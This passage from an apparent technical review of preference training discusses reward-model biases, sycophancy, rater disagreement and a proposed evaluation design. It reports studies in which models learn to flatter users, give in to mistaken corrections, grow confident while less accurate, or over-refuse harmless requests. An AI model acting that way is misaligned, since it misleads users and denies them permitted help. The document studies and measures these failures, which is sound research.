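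In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built matched pairs of answers to test reward models for five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Asking a language model to add jargon to an answer may change other things too, so they had it rewrite the result to remove the jargon and compared the two rewrites, which both contain the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per bias.

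The reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness. Some of this disagreement may come from the models' training data. When only one of two responses in that data used a list, human labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. In the matched test, the models scored the list version higher 89.5% of the time. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because people also preferred lists more often when nothing else changed.

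Bharadwaj and colleagues then added rejected responses with an exaggerated bias to the training data. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The models already favored sycophancy and lists no more than people did, so the new examples overcorrected them. The new rejected responses were biased versions of the old ones, so they differed from the chosen responses in quality as well as bias. Adding the bias to a copy of the chosen response would have isolated the effect of the bias better.

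A bias can also move to a feature that nobody is testing. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a length penalty during GRPO made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers shorter, as intended. The model also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved. They recommend also measuring several features in the trained model's own answers.

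Tests that use only matched pairs would miss other failures too. When Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer one refusal to another, compliant answers became more likely, but a test that compared only the two refusals could have shown an improvement. Safety tests therefore need to measure what the model writes.

They also need matched prompts, because a model that refuses everything would look safe on dangerous prompts alone. For the bleach question, one prompt could ask about mixing bleach with vinegar and the other about diluting bleach with cold water. The model should warn against the first, and refusing the second would be over-refusal.

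### Rejected responses that some people prefer

Most people would agree that reject A in the bleach example is bad, but for many prompts, people disagree because they want different things. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats.

If one randomly chosen rater labels each pair, the direct answer wins 60% of the time and DPO multiplies its odds by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. Starting from even odds, the ideal model gives the direct answer 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$, but 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Majority voting skews the labels further toward the direct answer, which wins about 65% of majority votes with three raters per pair and nearly all of them with a very large panel.

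Extra rejects can amplify the effect further. Suppose each rater sees a whole group and picks the best response, choosing at random among those in the preferred style. The softmax loss then learns these odds at $\beta = 1$, again starting from even odds:

| Responses in the group | Learned odds of a direct answer over one with caveats |
|---|---|
| 1 direct, 1 with caveats | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 direct, 4 with caveats | 6 to 1 |
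| 4 direct, 1 with caveats | 0.4 to 1 |

The raters are the same in every row. When a group has four cautious answers, the 40% of raters who like caveats split their choices among them, so each one loses more often. When it has four direct answers, the majority who prefer direct answers split their choices instead, and the model learns to prefer caveats. The softmax loss assumes that the odds between two responses don't depend on what else is in the group, which is false when raters have different tastes. Asking raters to compare two responses at a time keeps the odds at 1.5 to 1 in favor of the direct answer.

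An even split causes a different problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that pairwise data from people with opposite preferences can look exactly like data from people who don't care. The recorded preferences balance out in both cases, but only indifferent users would be happy with either answer. Similarly, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that aggregated labels reward a model equally for being decisive whether or not people agreed.

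For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated responses to prompts about gender. Raters of the same response disagreed in 85.3% of cases. DPO on all the individual ratings lowered toxicity by an average of 0.242 across seven models, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for responses on which everyone agreed. Averaging the ratings, which leaves one label per response just as majority voting does, lowered it by 0.229. This suggests that majority voting did worse because it discarded how strongly people felt, not just because it left fewer examples.

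Lower toxicity doesn't show that the models kept minority values, since a single model judged toxicity for everyone. But the choice of raters did affect the models. Those trained on liberals' judgments scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' judgments, and women's ratings led to slightly less toxic answers than men's. Agreement within each group was low, so a separate model for each group would still override many members' judgments.

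Some disagreement between raters is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from answers that people make up on the spot or give without having an opinion. Asking the same rater again later helps to tell these apart. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges that when only three raters label hate speech, a two-to-one split could reflect different values or one person misreading the text. Labeling one response as rejected decides the question for every user, so a developer who finds a stable split can instead treat the pair as a tie, or keep both responses and let users choose a style.

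### Whether rejections teach values better than preferences

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that training should concentrate on what people reject. What makes one answer better than another depends on the user, the context and many connected qualities, so no set of comparisons can specify it fully. A model may therefore learn an easy substitute, such as agreeing with the user. Cheng claims that errors, by contrast, such as a false statement or a leaked password, are wrong regardless of the rest of the answer, and that each prohibition rules out some possible answers without allowing any that were already ruled out.

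This is a position paper with no new experiments, and some of the studies it cites fit its argument poorly. In its best example, training only by penalizing wrong answers matched standard reinforcement learning in mathematics, where a checker can identify wrong answers. Another example, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from desirable responses as well as undesirable ones. When Blank and colleagues trained with KTO, sycophancy rose at least as much as with DPO.

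Training against a response also doesn't work like a prohibition. In the two-feature model, pushing down a single response moves the weights by an amount proportional to

$$-\big(\phi(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\phi]\big)$$

where $\phi$ lists the honesty and length of a response, and the expectation is the average over the model's current answers. Rejection alone is therefore still a comparison, with the model's average answer taking the place of the chosen response. If the wrong answers are longer than average, the model learns to be brief along with learning to be right. The lost probability also goes to whatever the model already considers likely, which is safe only if those answers are good.

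Prohibitions can conflict, too. "Don't discuss dangerous chemicals" and "don't withhold a safety warning" lead to different answers to the bleach question. A model can also obey a long list of prohibitions by refusing everything. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone need positive preferences. The narrower proposal of using prohibitions for safety and factual accuracy, and preferences for the rest, is more plausible.

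Cheng predicts that more capable models will give shorter, denser answers and be less sycophantic. The prediction about sycophancy conflicts with measurements by Blank and colleagues, in which larger models often gave in to users more. A direct test would be to show raters the same responses, ask half the raters which response is better and the other half what is wrong with the responses, and train on equal amounts of each kind of feedback.

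### An evaluation that separates number from difficulty

To find out how rejected responses affect the values a model learns, a developer needs to vary their number without changing their difficulty. One way is to sample 64 responses to each prompt from the model in training, score them with a reward model, and use the highest-scoring one as the chosen response in every run. The rejects for each run come from one of three bands of scores: one to two standard deviations below the prompt's mean, up to one below it, or up to one above it. If scores are roughly normal, even the lowest band contains about nine responses per prompt, which is enough to train with one, two or four rejects at each difficulty.

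With three random seeds, these nine combinations take 27 runs. A few more would rule out other explanations:

- Single-reject runs that draw a different reject from the same four on each pass would show whether variety matters more than group size.
- Runs with randomly shuffled labels would show what training does without any preference signal. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses such a control in an experiment on sycophancy.
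- Runs that only imitate the chosen responses would show what the rejects add.

Chosen and rejected responses should differ in length and formatting by the same average amount in every run, or the bands would differ in more than difficulty. Harder bands will contain more wrong labels, so a second judge should estimate the error rate in each band, and part of the dataset should consist of questions with known answers. The developer should tune $\beta$ and the learning rate separately for each number of rejects, using prompts that appear in neither the training data nor the final test.

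The main test would use about 500 held-out matched pairs for each value, written by people or by a model that produced none of the training data. At that size, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Each test needs a counterpart that catches overcorrection:

| Value | What differs within a matched pair | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | One true claim becomes false | The false version is longer and better formatted |
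| Sycophancy | The answer gives in to a mistaken user, or doesn't | The user's correction is right |
| Safety | The answer helps with a dangerous request, or refuses | A similar request is harmless |
| Brevity | One answer contains padding | The extra words are a warning that the user needs |
| Confidence | A doubtful claim has a caveat, or doesn't | The claim is well established |

Several people should judge each pair, and the results should record how many preferred each response. If 60% prefer one response and 40% prefer the other, a model that always picks the majority's choice has not matched their values.

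The developer should also sample new answers from every trained model and measure the same features in them. To find changes that nobody planned to test, a judge can list the most noticeable differences between answers from the trained and reference models, as *DCRM* does for 200 prompts. If the honesty score rises as rejects get harder and the other features change little, that would mean hard rejects teach honesty more precisely. If honesty improves only when the honest answer is also the longer one, the model has mostly learned to favor longer answers.
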